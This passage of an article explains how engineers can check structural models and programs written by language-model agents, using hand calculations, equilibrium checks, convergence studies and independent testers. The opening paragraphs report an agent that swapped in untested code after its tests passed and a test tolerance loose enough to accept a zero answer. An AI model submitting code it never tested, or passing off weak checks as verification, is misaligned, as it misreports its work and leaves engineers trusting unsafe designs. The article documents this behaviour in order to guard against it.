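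Agents can also test one version of the code and submit another. After its tests had passed, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how a program updated the plastic strain, the permanent deformation left after yielding. The new version gave a negative accumulated plastic strain, a running total that should never fall below zero. Fourteen of the 15 such cases came from SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the most recent run had finished without an error. It did not check that the agent had tested the submitted code. An office can guard against this by rerunning the tests on the file it receives. It should also rerun the solver, so that the reported results come from the same file.

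The rarest fault was a tolerance too loose for the test to fail. In one of Luna's tests, the allowed error was larger than the displacement the test was checking, so an answer of zero would have passed. The program failed all six of the benchmark's checks. For example, the overhang beam in the first section deflects by 24 mm at the load, so a test with a tolerance of 0.05 m (50 mm) would accept a beam that doesn't move. The fault is easy to spot if the test report gives the expected value and the tolerance side by side, in the same units.

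A model that writes good code may not write good tests. In a separate experiment, Hamdi and colleagues asked 15 language models for tests that would accept a correct program and reject deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the programs, but on average only 49.9% of its tests did this, compared with 82.6% for the leader, GPT-6 Astra. Luna came third with 74.3%, but being able to write good tests when asked did not stop it from submitting 68 wrong programs as an agent, more than any of the other five models.

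## Which checks expose a wrong result?

An engineer can find most of these mistakes with checks that predate language models. *Error Checking and the Black Box* (Jones, 2021) starts its checks of analysis software with the total load, the boundary conditions and the deflections. *Validating the Results of Structural Engineering Software* (Schwinger and Heller, 2010) recommends simple manual calculations. A model can pass any one of these checks and still be badly wrong in some other way, so an engineer needs to know which errors each check rules out.

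### A wrong beam that balances

Suppose an agent models the overhang beam from the first section and adds a roller at the free end, as Liu and colleagues' agent sometimes did. The beam now has a pin at 0 m and rollers at 5 m and 10 m, with the 10 kN load still at 9 m. The reactions now also depend on how the beam bends, because statics provides only two equations for the three unknown vertical reactions.

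If the stiffness is constant along the beam, the three-moment equation for continuous beams gives the moment M over the middle roller:

2M(L₁ + L₂) = −P b (L₂² − b²) / L₂

Both spans, L₁ and L₂, are 5 m, and b is the 1 m from the load to the end roller. So 20M = −48, and M = −2.4 kNm, where the minus sign means hogging. The reactions follow from the balance of each span:

- Pin: −2.4 / 5 = −0.48 kN
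- End roller: (10 × 4 − 2.4) / 5 = 7.52 kN
- Middle roller: 10 + 0.48 − 7.52 = 2.96 kN

| Result | Correct beam | Beam with the invented roller |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction at 0 m | −8 kN | −0.48 kN |
| Reaction at 5 m | 18 kN | 2.96 kN |
| Reaction at 10 m | None | 7.52 kN |
| Largest moment | 40 kNm, hogging, over the roller | 7.52 kNm, sagging, under the load |
| Deflection at the load | 24 mm down | 0.44 mm down |
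| Deflection at the right end | 31 mm down | 0 |

In the faulty model, the largest moment is less than a fifth of its true value and has the wrong sign, so a designer who trusted the model would size the reinforcement for too small a moment and put most of it near the wrong face.

### Reading the model back

Before looking at any result, the engineer should list the supports, loads, units and sections in the finished solver model and compare them with the problem statement. For the faulty beam, this takes a few seconds and shows that the model has three supports instead of the two in the statement. The list has to come from the script or the solver, like the summary that a user confirms before a run.

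A load's position and direction need checking as well as its size. Writing each value with its unit and converting it by hand once helps catch unit errors. Cross-sections need checking as carefully as supports, because a column with a beam's cross-section looks normal in a line drawing.

Engineer-it's *Control strategies for structural design* calls for special care when software generates the analysis model automatically. An engineer must review any change the software makes to the model and be able to override it. This advice predates language-model agents but applies well to them.

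Part of the reading can be automated. The scripting companion to *Calculation models*, a guide from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), tells script writers to check that each input is the right parameter, in the right units and of the right data type. It also notes that these checks can stop a script from using a force as a length, but cannot show whether it is the right force.

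### When the software's own data is wrong

Reading back a steel section's name does not confirm that the program holds the right properties for it. *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (CROSS, 2026) describes a section with wrong data in a program's built-in database. CROSS, short for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, publishes anonymised versions of safety concerns that engineers submit, with comments from an expert panel (IStructE, *What we’re learning from CROSS*). CROSS concludes from this case that offices need varied quality assurance.

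In October 2025 the software company Dlubal announced corrections to its catalogue of Hybox steel sections. According to Dlubal's *Cold-Formed Square and Rectangular Hollow Sections* (2025), two rectangular sections had inaccurate moments of inertia, and the program had rounded some plastic section moduli too heavily.

If a catalogue lists the wrong properties for a section, an agent that correctly picks that section will still produce a wrong model. Every other model in the office that uses the section will have the same error. On the overhang beam, a wrong moment of inertia would affect only the deflections, but in a frame it would also change how the members share the load.

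The remedy is to compare the numbers with the manufacturer's table, or to calculate them from the dimensions. For a rectangular hollow section with outer width b and height h, and inner width b₁ and height h₁:

I = (b h³ − b₁ h₁³) / 12

This estimate is slightly high because it ignores the rounded corners. The engineer can use it to catch a misplaced digit, but needs the table to catch an error of 2%.

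### Force and moment equilibrium

Next, the engineer adds up the reactions and compares them with the loads. On the faulty beam the vertical forces balance:

−0.48 + 2.96 + 7.52 = 10 kN

So do the moments about the pin:

2.96 × 5 + 7.52 × 10 = 90 kNm = 10 × 9

Both checks pass because the solver has correctly balanced the loads on a beam with the wrong supports. Any set of supports that can hold the beam up will produce reactions that balance the loads, so checking equilibrium of the whole structure can hardly ever expose an invented support.

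It is much better at finding wrong loads, such as a stretched distributed load, provided the engineer takes the intended loads from the problem statement. The moment check can also find a load of the right size in the wrong place. For example, a 10 kN load at 8 m has the right total, but its moment about the pin is 80 kNm instead of 90 kNm.

Equilibrium is more revealing when the engineer applies it to one part of a structure. For a girder with a uniform load w over a span L, statics fixes this sum, whatever the stiffness of the columns:

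sagging moment at mid-span + average hogging moment at the two ends = w L² / 8

For the plane frames in the third section, with 10 kN/m on 6 m girders, the sagging moment at mid-span plus the average of the two hogging end moments must equal 45 kNm for every girder. In one frame, an agent left the load off element 25, so the sum for that girder would have been zero. The check would not detect a wrong column section, which would change how the 45 kNm divides between mid-span and ends but not the sum.

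Reactions can also balance when the model is too coarse. NAFEMS's *Modelling Beam Members with Finite Elements* describes a beam fixed at both ends and modelled with two elements. With the load at mid-span, the reactions match the software supplier's documentation. When the load moves to three-quarters of the span, the reactions still satisfy force and moment equilibrium, but this no longer proves that the end moments are right, because statics leaves one constant moment undetermined.

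### The deflected shape

The correct beam rises about 3 mm between the pin and the roller, then deflects downward by 24 mm at the load and 31 mm at the right end. In the faulty model, the right end does not move. A free end 1 m from a load must move, so the zero displacement shows that the end is constrained in the model.

In a frame, a plot of the deflected shape can reveal a girder that bends upwards under a downward load, or two bays that move apart because they do not share a column. But plotting programs usually enlarge the movements to make them visible, so 0.44 mm may look as large as 24 mm. The engineer also has to read the numbers to catch errors such as a wrong Young's modulus (E), which changes only the scale of a beam's deflected shape.

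### Hand formulas and bounding cases

The quickest hand calculation for this beam is the moment over the roller, given in the first section as 10 kN × 4 m = 40 kNm. It treats the overhang as a cantilever, so it needs only the load and its distance from the roller.

The faulty model gives 2.4 kNm there. Material and section choices can't explain the difference, because neither appears in the calculation. The hand calculation exposes the error because it starts from the problem statement. If the engineer had copied the supports from the script, the hand answer would have been wrong too.

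Where no exact formula is handy, a simpler structure often gives a limit. Suppose the overhang were a cantilever, rigidly fixed at the roller. Its deflection at the load would be

P a³ / (3EI) = 10 × 4³ / (3 × 20,000) = 0.0107 m, or 10.7 mm.

The real beam can also rotate over the roller, so it must sink further than this. The correct 24 mm passes and the faulty 0.44 mm fails. An engineer can bound a result for a building in the same way by running the model with pinned and then fixed column bases, if the real bases are somewhere in between.

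Some simplifications help keep a design safe from the start. An engineer quoted in Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* advises designers who can't predict how masonry walls will behave in a model to include them only as loads. The modelled walls then can't support parts of the building they shouldn't. The engineer concedes that this is inconvenient but says it tends to be safe.

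### Patch tests and rigid-body tests

These two tests matter most when an agent has written its own elements, as in FEM-Bench, or has assembled an unfamiliar kind of model.

A patch test applies movements to the edges of a small group of irregularly shaped elements, chosen so that the stress should be the same everywhere. For a thin steel plate with E = 200,000 MPa and Poisson's ratio 0.3, the tester could prescribe a horizontal movement of 0.001x and a vertical movement of −0.0003y. The solver should compute a horizontal stress of 200 MPa and no vertical or shear stress in every element. If the stresses differ from one element to the next, the element code is faulty.

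Comparing the stresses with their expected values also tests the choice of equations. In the stretched-plate experiment in the second section, Llama 3.3 used equations for a plate whose thickness cannot change. In this test, that code would have reported about 235 MPa horizontally and 35 MPa vertically. Those stresses would have been uniform, so a tester who checked only for uniformity would have missed the error.

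A rigid-body test moves or rotates the whole structure without bending it, which should produce no internal force. The test can also remove the supports and count the movements that meet no resistance. A connected plane structure should have three (two translations and one rotation), and a three-dimensional one should have six. A plane frame whose two halves share no nodes would have six.

Abbey (2015) uses a vibration analysis to check whether a part is fully supported. In one case study, the first three modes are rigid-body movements, and the fourth is the first to deform the part. Once the part is fully supported, the first three modes all deform it.

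The test can expose the invented roller if the engineer removes only the two supports given in the problem statement. The beam should then have three free movements, but the leftover roller reduces them to two. If the engineer tells the program to delete every support, it also deletes the invented one, and the model passes the test.

### Mesh refinement

A finite element result usually depends on the size of the elements, so an engineer can check it by repeating the analysis on finer meshes and seeing whether the result settles. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, the NPARC Alliance's tutorial on fluid-flow simulation, describes this method for two or more successively finer grids. With three grids, the engineer can also estimate how fast the error falls as the grid is refined.

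Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the results on the fine, medium and coarse meshes, with elements r times longer at each step from fine to coarse. The observed order p is

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r.

An order of 2 means that halving the elements divides the error by four. Richardson extrapolation then estimates the result for infinitely small elements:

f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1).

The beam elements in the OpenSees script are exact at the nodes for this loading, so refinement changes nothing. To show the formulas at work, suppose the agent had used a cruder two-node element, which works out bending from a single point at its middle. Ignoring shear deformation, the correct overhang beam would give these deflections at the load:

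| Element length | Deflection at the load |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 23.70000 mm |
| 0.5 m | 23.92500 mm |
| 0.25 m | 23.98125 mm |

The two differences are 0.225 mm and 0.05625 mm, so

p = ln(0.225 / 0.05625) / ln 2 = 2

f₀ ≈ 23.98125 + 0.05625 / (2² − 1) = 24.000 mm.

This is the exact answer. In practice the exact answer is unknown, so engineers put a margin around the fine-mesh result. Volupe's *Grid Convergence Index (GCI) calculator* gives a common formula, in which eₐ is the relative change between the two finest meshes:

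GCI = 1.25 eₐ / (rᵖ − 1)

The estimate here is 1.25 × 0.00235 / 3, or about 0.1%. Volupe adds that it leaves out modelling errors. The faulty beam has such an error, and its deflection would settle just as neatly, but at the wrong value of 0.44 mm.

The formulas also assume that the meshes are fine enough for the error to fall at a steady rate. If p is far from the order that the element should achieve, or if the result rises on one refinement and falls on the next, the engineer should refine further before extrapolating. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the calculated stress may grow without limit as the mesh gets finer instead of converging.

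### Sleipner A

In 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A offshore platform sank in a Norwegian fjord while builders were lowering it to receive its deck. Its walls met around small triangular spaces called tricells, which filled with water. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that one tricell wall failed under about 65 m of water. The total loss was about $700 million.

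The finite element analysis had underestimated the shear force at the ends of that wall, by about 45% according to NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) and by 47% according to an extract from the report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The mesh contained distorted elements, and it was coarse because the designers had modelled the complete structure at once.

A hand calculation needs no mesh, as NAFEMS's simplified version shows, with a pressure of 1 N/m² acting on a wall that spans 5 m. By symmetry, each end carries half the load, so the shear force is 1 × 5 / 2 = 2.5 N per metre of wall height. A result 45% too low would be about 1.4 N, an obvious error beside the hand figure. If the ends are fully fixed, the hand formula gives an end moment of 2.083 Nm. This is an upper bound, and the refined finite element model gave about seven-eighths of it.

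How an engineer extracts the force from the model can matter as much as the mesh. In NAFEMS's rework, the nodal forces gave exactly 2.5 N on every mesh. When the analyst added up the stresses across the wall instead, the shear force had the wrong sign on one side of the section in coarse meshes. Even on the finest mesh, the two sides still differed by 0.47 N. An agent's report should therefore state which method produced each force.

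The software covered several thousand locations and several hundred load cases, and the designers manually checked only those it flagged as critical. It did not flag the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the shear force and overestimated the wall's strength. Formal quality assurance did not find the errors either. An engineer who reviews an agent's work should choose at least some of the places to check before seeing the results.

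Using the correct shear force alone might not have prevented the wall from failing. Collins and colleagues report that the design code's strength formula predicted failure at 120 m of water, while a safety factor of 1.5 required only 105 m. If that prediction already used the correct shear force, the wall would have passed the code check. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors, one in the analysis and one in the reinforcement layout. Still, a hand calculation would have revealed a large discrepancy for the designers to investigate, and engineers later designed the replacement platform by hand.

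### Known and manufactured solutions

An engineer can test the solver itself on a problem with a known answer. Software companies publish such tests. Tekla's *1st order linear* (2019) compares a solver's results with beam theory for a cantilever loaded at its tip, and the reaction, support moment and deflection match. NAFEMS advises engineers to run a test that resembles the real job before the main analysis, partly because it shows how fine the mesh needs to be.

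If no textbook answer fits, a programmer can manufacture one by choosing the solution first and working backwards to the load. Take a simply supported beam 10 m long with EI = 20,000 kNm², and choose a deflection of w = 0.01 sin(πx/10) metres. The beam equation, EI w'''' = q, then requires the load

q = 20,000 × 0.01 × (π/10)⁴ sin(πx/10) = 1.95 sin(πx/10) kN/m.

A program that solves the beam equation correctly must return a deflection of 10 mm at mid-length under this load, within its mesh error. That error should also shrink at the expected order as the mesh gets finer. The second test is stricter because a small coding mistake can still produce a roughly correct answer on one mesh, but it usually stops the error from shrinking at the expected order.

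Such tests have fewer errors to find when an agent only writes input for an established solver. They also don't check whether the input describes the particular beam correctly, so OpenSees would pass all of them and still solve the model with three supports.

### A second solver

Running the same job in a second program can expose translation errors, a wrong default setting or a bad entry in one program's section catalogue. But if a converter copies the faulty OpenSees model into SAP2000, both programs will report the same wrong values of −0.48, 2.96 and 7.52 kN. Solvers that read the same JSON file share its errors in the same way. If an engineer instead builds the second model from the problem statement, it will give −8 and 18 kN, and the disagreement will lead the engineer to the extra roller in the OpenSees model.

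Two programs can also agree on an inexact answer. Tekla's *2nd order linear* (2019) tests a cantilever under sideways and axial load, and the tip deflection matches an independent package's to four decimal places. But the model has only one element, and Tekla notes that more elements would bring the result closer to the exact value.

| Check | Result for the beam with the invented roller | Exposes the error? |
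|---|---|---|
| Read back the supports | Three supports, but the statement has two | Yes |
| Read back loads, units and sections | All correct | No |
| Force equilibrium | 10 kN up, 10 kN down | No |
| Moment equilibrium about the pin | 90 kNm each way | No |
| Deflected shape | Right end does not move | Yes |
| Cantilever moment over the middle roller | 2.4 kNm, should be 40 kNm | Yes |
| Patch test | Elements are sound | No |
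| Rigid-body test, stated supports removed | Two free movements, should be three | Yes |
| Mesh refinement | No change | No |
| Known or manufactured solution | Solver is sound | No |
| Second solver, copied model | Same wrong reactions | No |
| Second solver, model built from the statement | −8 and 18 kN | Yes |

### Where the published standards fit

ASME's standards cover the later rows of the table most directly. *An Illustration of the Concepts of Verification and Validation* (ASME, 2012) works through one example in detail. The steps are to verify the code against an analytical solution, verify the calculation by mesh convergence, compare the predictions with experiments, and then decide whether the model is adequate.

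The faulty beam would pass both verification steps. A comparison with an experiment would expose the fault, but a designer rarely has measurements of an unbuilt structure. An office that uses agents therefore also needs to check the inputs against the problem statement before any other check.

The main standard, ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019, reaffirmed 2025), is written for complex systems where a wrong prediction would have serious consequences, but it allows less effort for simple, low-risk work. For a routine beam or frame in an established solver, the read-back, an equilibrium check, a check of the deflected shape and one or two hand calculations seem a reasonable minimum. Mesh refinement becomes essential once the model has plates or solid parts, and patch tests and manufactured solutions become essential once the agent writes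 its own finite elements.

### Setting tolerances

Engineers should set each tolerance before the run, since it is tempting afterwards to choose one that the result meets. How tight it should be depends on the check:

- Supports, members and loaded nodes have to match exactly. One extra roller is not a small error.
- Equilibrium should hold to within rounding. For the overhang beam, 0.01 kN, or 0.1% of the load, is generous.
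- A result that should be zero, such as the horizontal reaction, needs a limit in kilonewtons, because a percentage of zero is zero.
- An exact hand formula justifies a tight limit, perhaps 1%. An approximate one needs a limit as wide as its own error, and a bound works in one direction only.
- The comparison must include the sign, so 8 kN upward at the pin is a failure.

NAFEMS treats a mesh error below 5% as reasonable engineering accuracy in its Sleipner study but asks for 1% in its beam exercise. The member's spare capacity is a good guide to which figure is appropriate. If the calculated moment uses 90% of a beam's strength, the beam is overloaded once the true moment is about 11% higher than calculated, so a 10% tolerance would be too loose. If the calculated moment uses only 50%, the same tolerance might do no harm.

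Tolerances can also be too tight. If correct models keep failing, people will start to ignore the warnings or loosen every limit at once.

### Making a failure stop the work

A failed check is of little use if the results still reach the next stage. The IStructE guidance tells authors to make scripts "fail fast" on bad inputs, and it warns that a script that carries on after an error can be dangerous. For the overhang beam, these lines could replace the `ops.analyze(1)` command and everything after it in the original script:

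```python
def require(ok, message):
    if not ok:
        raise RuntimeError(message)

require(ops.analyze(1) == 0, "Analysis failed")
ops.reactions()

stated_supports = [0.0, 5.0]        # m, from the problem statement
for n in ops.getNodeTags():
    x, R = ops.nodeCoord(n)[0], ops.nodeReaction(n)[1]
    require(x in stated_supports or abs(R) < 0.01,
            f"Reaction of {R:.2f} kN at {x} m, but no support there")

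M = abs(ops.eleForce(2)[2])         # moment over the roller, kNm
require(abs(M - 40.0) < 0.4,
        f"Moment over the roller is {M:.2f} kNm, should be 40")
```

With the invented roller, the script stops and reports a reaction of 7.52 kN at 10 m, where there should be no support. IStructE also advises naming the faulty value and explaining what is wrong with it, as this message does. The read-back is still needed because the loop can't detect an extra support that carries no vertical force under this load.

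The person who sets the expected values, here the support positions and the 40 kNm, should keep them in a file that the agent cannot edit. The program that sizes the members should accept results only with a record that every check passed on that version of the model. It should treat a missing check as a failure. After a correction, the office should rerun all the checks, because a repair to the supports can alter the loads.

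IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate* has a place for this record. The certificate includes a statement that the calculation package meets its acceptance criteria, and an engineer can honestly sign it only if someone has written those criteria down.

The checks also need testing. IStructE recommends trying cases that should fail as well as cases that should pass, including zeros, negative values and unrealistic extremes. An office could keep a small set of deliberately broken models, such as this beam with its extra roller, a frame with one unloaded girder and a column with a beam's section. If any of them passes the checks after a software update, the office should stop using the agent's results until it finds out why.

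## Can another program or another model do the checking?

An office can hand some of this checking to software. A second language model can read the agent's script and look for mistakes, or write tests for a script that it never sees. A conventional program, such as a solver or a code-compliance checker, can calculate the results and compare them with the limits in a building code. Each would treat the overhang beam with the invented roller differently:

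| Checker | What it works from | What happens to the invented roller |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads | Problem statement and script | It finds the roller if it compares the supports carefully |
| Language model that tests | Problem statement and the running model | It finds the roller if a test expects 18 kN at 5 m |
| Conventional program | Finished model and fixed limits | It probably accepts the beam, because the beam hardly bends |

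### A language model that reads the design

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a checker that only reads. In its system, a language model proposes changes to the layout and member sizes of a building. A physics engine then analyses the design under gravity, wind and earthquake loads and accepts or rejects it. In one experiment, a language model made that decision instead, using the brief, the code limits and the design's parameters, but no analysis results.

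This judge accepted a design in 49.4% of the runs, but only 20.6% of the runs produced a design that complied, so 58.4% of the designs it accepted broke at least one limit. A stronger language model had a similar error rate, 56.9%, and took about three times as long. When the physics engine decided instead, 77.8% of the runs ended with a compliant design.

The judge's task was very hard, since an engineer couldn't tell how far a tower sways from its dimensions alone either. A language model may do much better at comparing the supports in a script with those in the problem statement, because that needs no calculation. The experiment is mainly a reason not to ask a language model whether a structure is strong or stiff enough without giving it an analysis.

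A model used as a checker may also lean towards approval. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 language models whether statements were true, and many said yes too often. The researchers therefore paired each statement with its opposite, since a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. On most datasets, these contradictions exposed at least 71% of the false statements that two models had both accepted. The share fell to between 30% and 78% once the researchers corrected for the tendency to say yes.

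An office could use the same trick by asking the model both "Is the right end free?" and "Does the right end have a support?" But this won't catch a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that answers no to the first question and yes to the second when the end is actually free.

### A tester that cannot see the code

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* describes an exploratory experiment in which one agent wrote the code and another tested it. Both received the task specification but kept separate conversation histories. The coder could run its program up to three times before it had to hand a version to the tester.

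The tester received a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. It wrote tests from the specification, then sent the coder comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. It kept its tests and reran them on each new version, although it could rewrite or remove them. Only the tester could submit the program, and only when every test passed. This should prevent the coder from testing one version and submitting another.

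Hamdi and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 and tried them in both roles, with five runs on each of the 17 FEM-Bench tasks:

| | Astra codes, Fable tests | Fable codes, Astra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 79 of 85 | 75 of 85 |
| Wrong programs that the tester approved | 6 | 10 |
| Pass@3 | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Pass^3 | 88.8% | 84.7% |
| Correct programs from the coder alone, in one pass | 70 of 85 | 74 of 85 |

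The pair with Astra as coder and Fable as tester had the highest scores in the study, including for Pass^3, the chance that all three attempts are correct. When Fable wrote the code and Astra tested it, the tester added very little. Fable had already written 74 correct programs alone, and its Pass@3 was slightly higher without the tester, at 93.5%.

It is hard to say how much of Astra's improvement came from having a separate tester, because the pair could also do things that Astra alone could not. Astra alone wrote each program in a single response and could not run it, while the pair could run code, revise it up to 50 times and use up to two million tokens per run. Hamdi and colleagues did not test Astra or Fable as a single agent with the same budget, and they leave that comparison to future work. The better pairing cost about 77 cents per run.

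All six wrong approvals from the better pairing, and nine of the ten from the other, came from two tasks in which the coder had to supply the formulas for the Specht plate element. On those two tasks, Astra got three of ten runs right alone and four with a tester, while Fable got two right alone and one with a tester. On the other 15 tasks, Astra got 67 of 75 runs right alone and all 75 with a tester.

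The testers probably had no reliable source for the Specht formulas either. Yet when Hamdi and colleagues separately asked Astra and Fable to write tests for the Specht shape functions, all their tests accepted the correct program and rejected the deliberately faulty ones. When the same two models acted as testers in the paired experiment, they approved wrong programs in eight of ten runs on the same task. An agent's real mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones, so an office that tries out a checker on deliberately broken models may overestimate how well it works.

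### Three versions of a rubber-like solid

One run shows how a tester can help. The task was to write a program that calculates how a rubber-like (hyperelastic) solid deforms, without ready-made helper functions. Fable wrote the code and Astra tested it.

Fable's first version matched an exact solution for a uniform deformation to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. A coder that checked its own work might well have stopped there. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Its comments led Fable to correct the tangent, the stiffness that the solver recalculates as the solid deforms, but four tests still failed.

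Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount in the same direction. Every point inside should have moved with it, but an interior node ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the shape functions and corrected it in the third version. That version passed the benchmark and all 27 tests Astra had written by then, and Astra had not removed any tests.

A rigid-body test, which engineers have long used, revealed the last mistake. The tester contributed by choosing cases that the coder had not tried and keeping the earlier tests in place while the program changed.

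A separate tester can't make up for missing information, though. If a problem statement for the overhang beam leaves out the roller's position, the coder and the tester may both put it at the right-hand end, and the wrong beam model will pass the test.

### A checker that sends its results back

A conventional checker can also guide repairs. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a loop that works this way. Agents propose a design, OpenSees analyses it, and an ordinary program compares the results with design-code limits on deflection, stress and, for truss members in compression, slenderness.

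If the design fails, the program reports to the language model which limit it broke, by how much and what to change. For example, it might report a deflection 21% too large and recommend a deeper section or a better grade of material. This repair process can repeat for up to ten rounds. Once a design complies, a further step tries to improve its overall score for safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability.

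Luo and colleagues tested the loop on 44 beams, trusses and frames, with ten runs each. Without feedback, a single prompt, one agent with tools, and the full team of five agents all scored 56.8% for compliance, so adding agents alone made no difference. Compliance rose to 98.6% when the checker's results went back to the agents.

The improvement came from the trusses and frames, whose first designs were often too weak. None of them complied without feedback. With feedback, all the trusses and 93.3% of the frame runs did. The remaining failures, about six, were all frames that needed a different layout, which the loop couldn't provide because it could change only materials and member sizes. It marked those designs as failed and left them to the engineer, as a checker should.

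The language model ran on a setting that makes it give nearly the same answer each time, so the ten repeats add little evidence, and the 56.8% is effectively 25 of 44 designs. More importantly, the 98.6% comes from the same checker that guided the repairs, so it measures how often the loop satisfied that checker, not how often the designs were safe.

### What the checker cannot see

Before each analysis, the program in Luo and colleagues' loop checks that the model has nodes, at least one restrained movement and a correctly applied load. It also draws the structure for the user to confirm. If the user misses an invented roller in the drawing, the later checks could make matters worse.

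Their deflection limit for a cantilever is 1/200 of its length, which allows 25 mm for the 5 m overhang. In the correct model, the free end sinks by 31 mm, so the beam fails and the agent has to stiffen it. With the invented roller, the beam has two supported spans, each with a limit of 1/300 of 5 m, or about 17 mm. It deflects by less than 1 mm and passes without changes.

An omitted load has the same effect. If wind is left out of a frame's loading, the loop will size the columns for gravity alone and report that they comply. As it trims the design to the limits it checks, it may also remove spare strength that would have helped resist the wind. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the loop cut material use by 5.8% and the average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7, which is still a wide margin for these simple structures.

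The checker also ignores any rule that nobody has programmed into it. Jiang and colleagues measured how much this can matter by holding some checks back from their design loop. They ran it three times on each of 130 buildings, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash the results were:

| Check | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Limits inside the loop | 91.3% |
| Recorded earthquakes, held back | 60.8% |
| Wind over time, held back | 70.0% |
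| Beam proportions, held back | 46.4% |
| All four | 35.6% |

With three other language models, 24% to 28% of runs passed everything. The held-back analyses use the same physical model as the loop, so they can't reveal a mistake in that model. The true rates may therefore be even lower.

The rule on beam proportions requires a beam's clear span to be at least four times its depth. The loop tended to thicken the columns before it tried a different layout, which shortened the clear span. It had tuned its designs to the limits it was given, which did not include this rule. When Jiang and colleagues added the rule to the loop, the share of runs that met the in-loop limits fell from 91.3% to 61.5%, but the share that passed every check rose from 35.6% to 45.4%. The average volume of concrete also fell by about 10%.

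An office that uses such a loop should ask for a list of the load cases and clauses it covers, and keep a few checks outside it. Once the loop uses those checks for repairs, they no longer give independent evidence.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose one check misses 10% of wrong models and another misses 5%. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 0.5% of wrong models get past both. The correct rule is:

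P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

The second factor is 5% only if the second check works as well on the errors that the first one missed as on all the others. It doesn't in the overhang beam example, where the invented roller passes the moment check for the same reason it passes the force check, so the second check adds no protection against that error.

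Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that includes the overlap. With p₁ and p₂ as the two miss rates, and ρ as the correlation between the misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the rate at which both checks would miss an error if they were independent. The second, the covariance, is how much more often than that they miss together. The total can't exceed the smaller miss rate, because every error that both checks miss is also one that the better check misses.

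For an office that produces two wrong models a year, as in the earlier example of 200 models at 99% accuracy, the correlation makes a large difference:

| Correlation ρ | Wrong models that pass both checks | Average time between undetected wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 100 years |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 23 years |
| 0.50 | 3.8% | 13 years |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 10 years |

An office will rarely know how often its two checks miss the same errors. Unless it has measured this, the safe assumption is that their combined miss rate is the same as that of the better check alone, which is 5% here.

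### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that if separate people wrote the same program, their mistakes would be independent. If three versions run side by side and the majority decides, a mistake in one does no harm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

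Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Twenty-three of them were right more than 99.9% of the time.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, that would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight versions failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when rounding matters. More than one programmer forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

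In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests. If the programs failed independently, this would be expected on about 115.

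Using different programming languages did not help much. Shape of Code reports between 424 and 426 shared failures within each language, so nearly the same inputs must have made programs fail in all three.

The two studies disagree about the cause of shared errors. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, while Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought that none of the shared faults they described came from ambiguity. A clearer problem statement would remove many shared errors if Ron and colleagues are right, but it will help less if some parts of a problem are harder than others. Both explanations seem plausible for structural models, where a support may be missing from the problem statement or easy to misread.

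Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131, and 68% of the possible trios had no failures. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for a trio would have been less than one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one language model wrote all the programs, that share was below 30%. An engineer who asks the same agent for three models and trusts the majority therefore gets much less protection than it seems.

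### Does a different language model help?

Language models also share mistakes when they judge work instead of writing it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives a striking example, in which nine models classified the same 1,000 or so items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence predicts fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation between k judges, φ, into a number of independent votes:

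k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges were worth about two.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Those models are now old, but the paper also found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so newer models may not be more independent.

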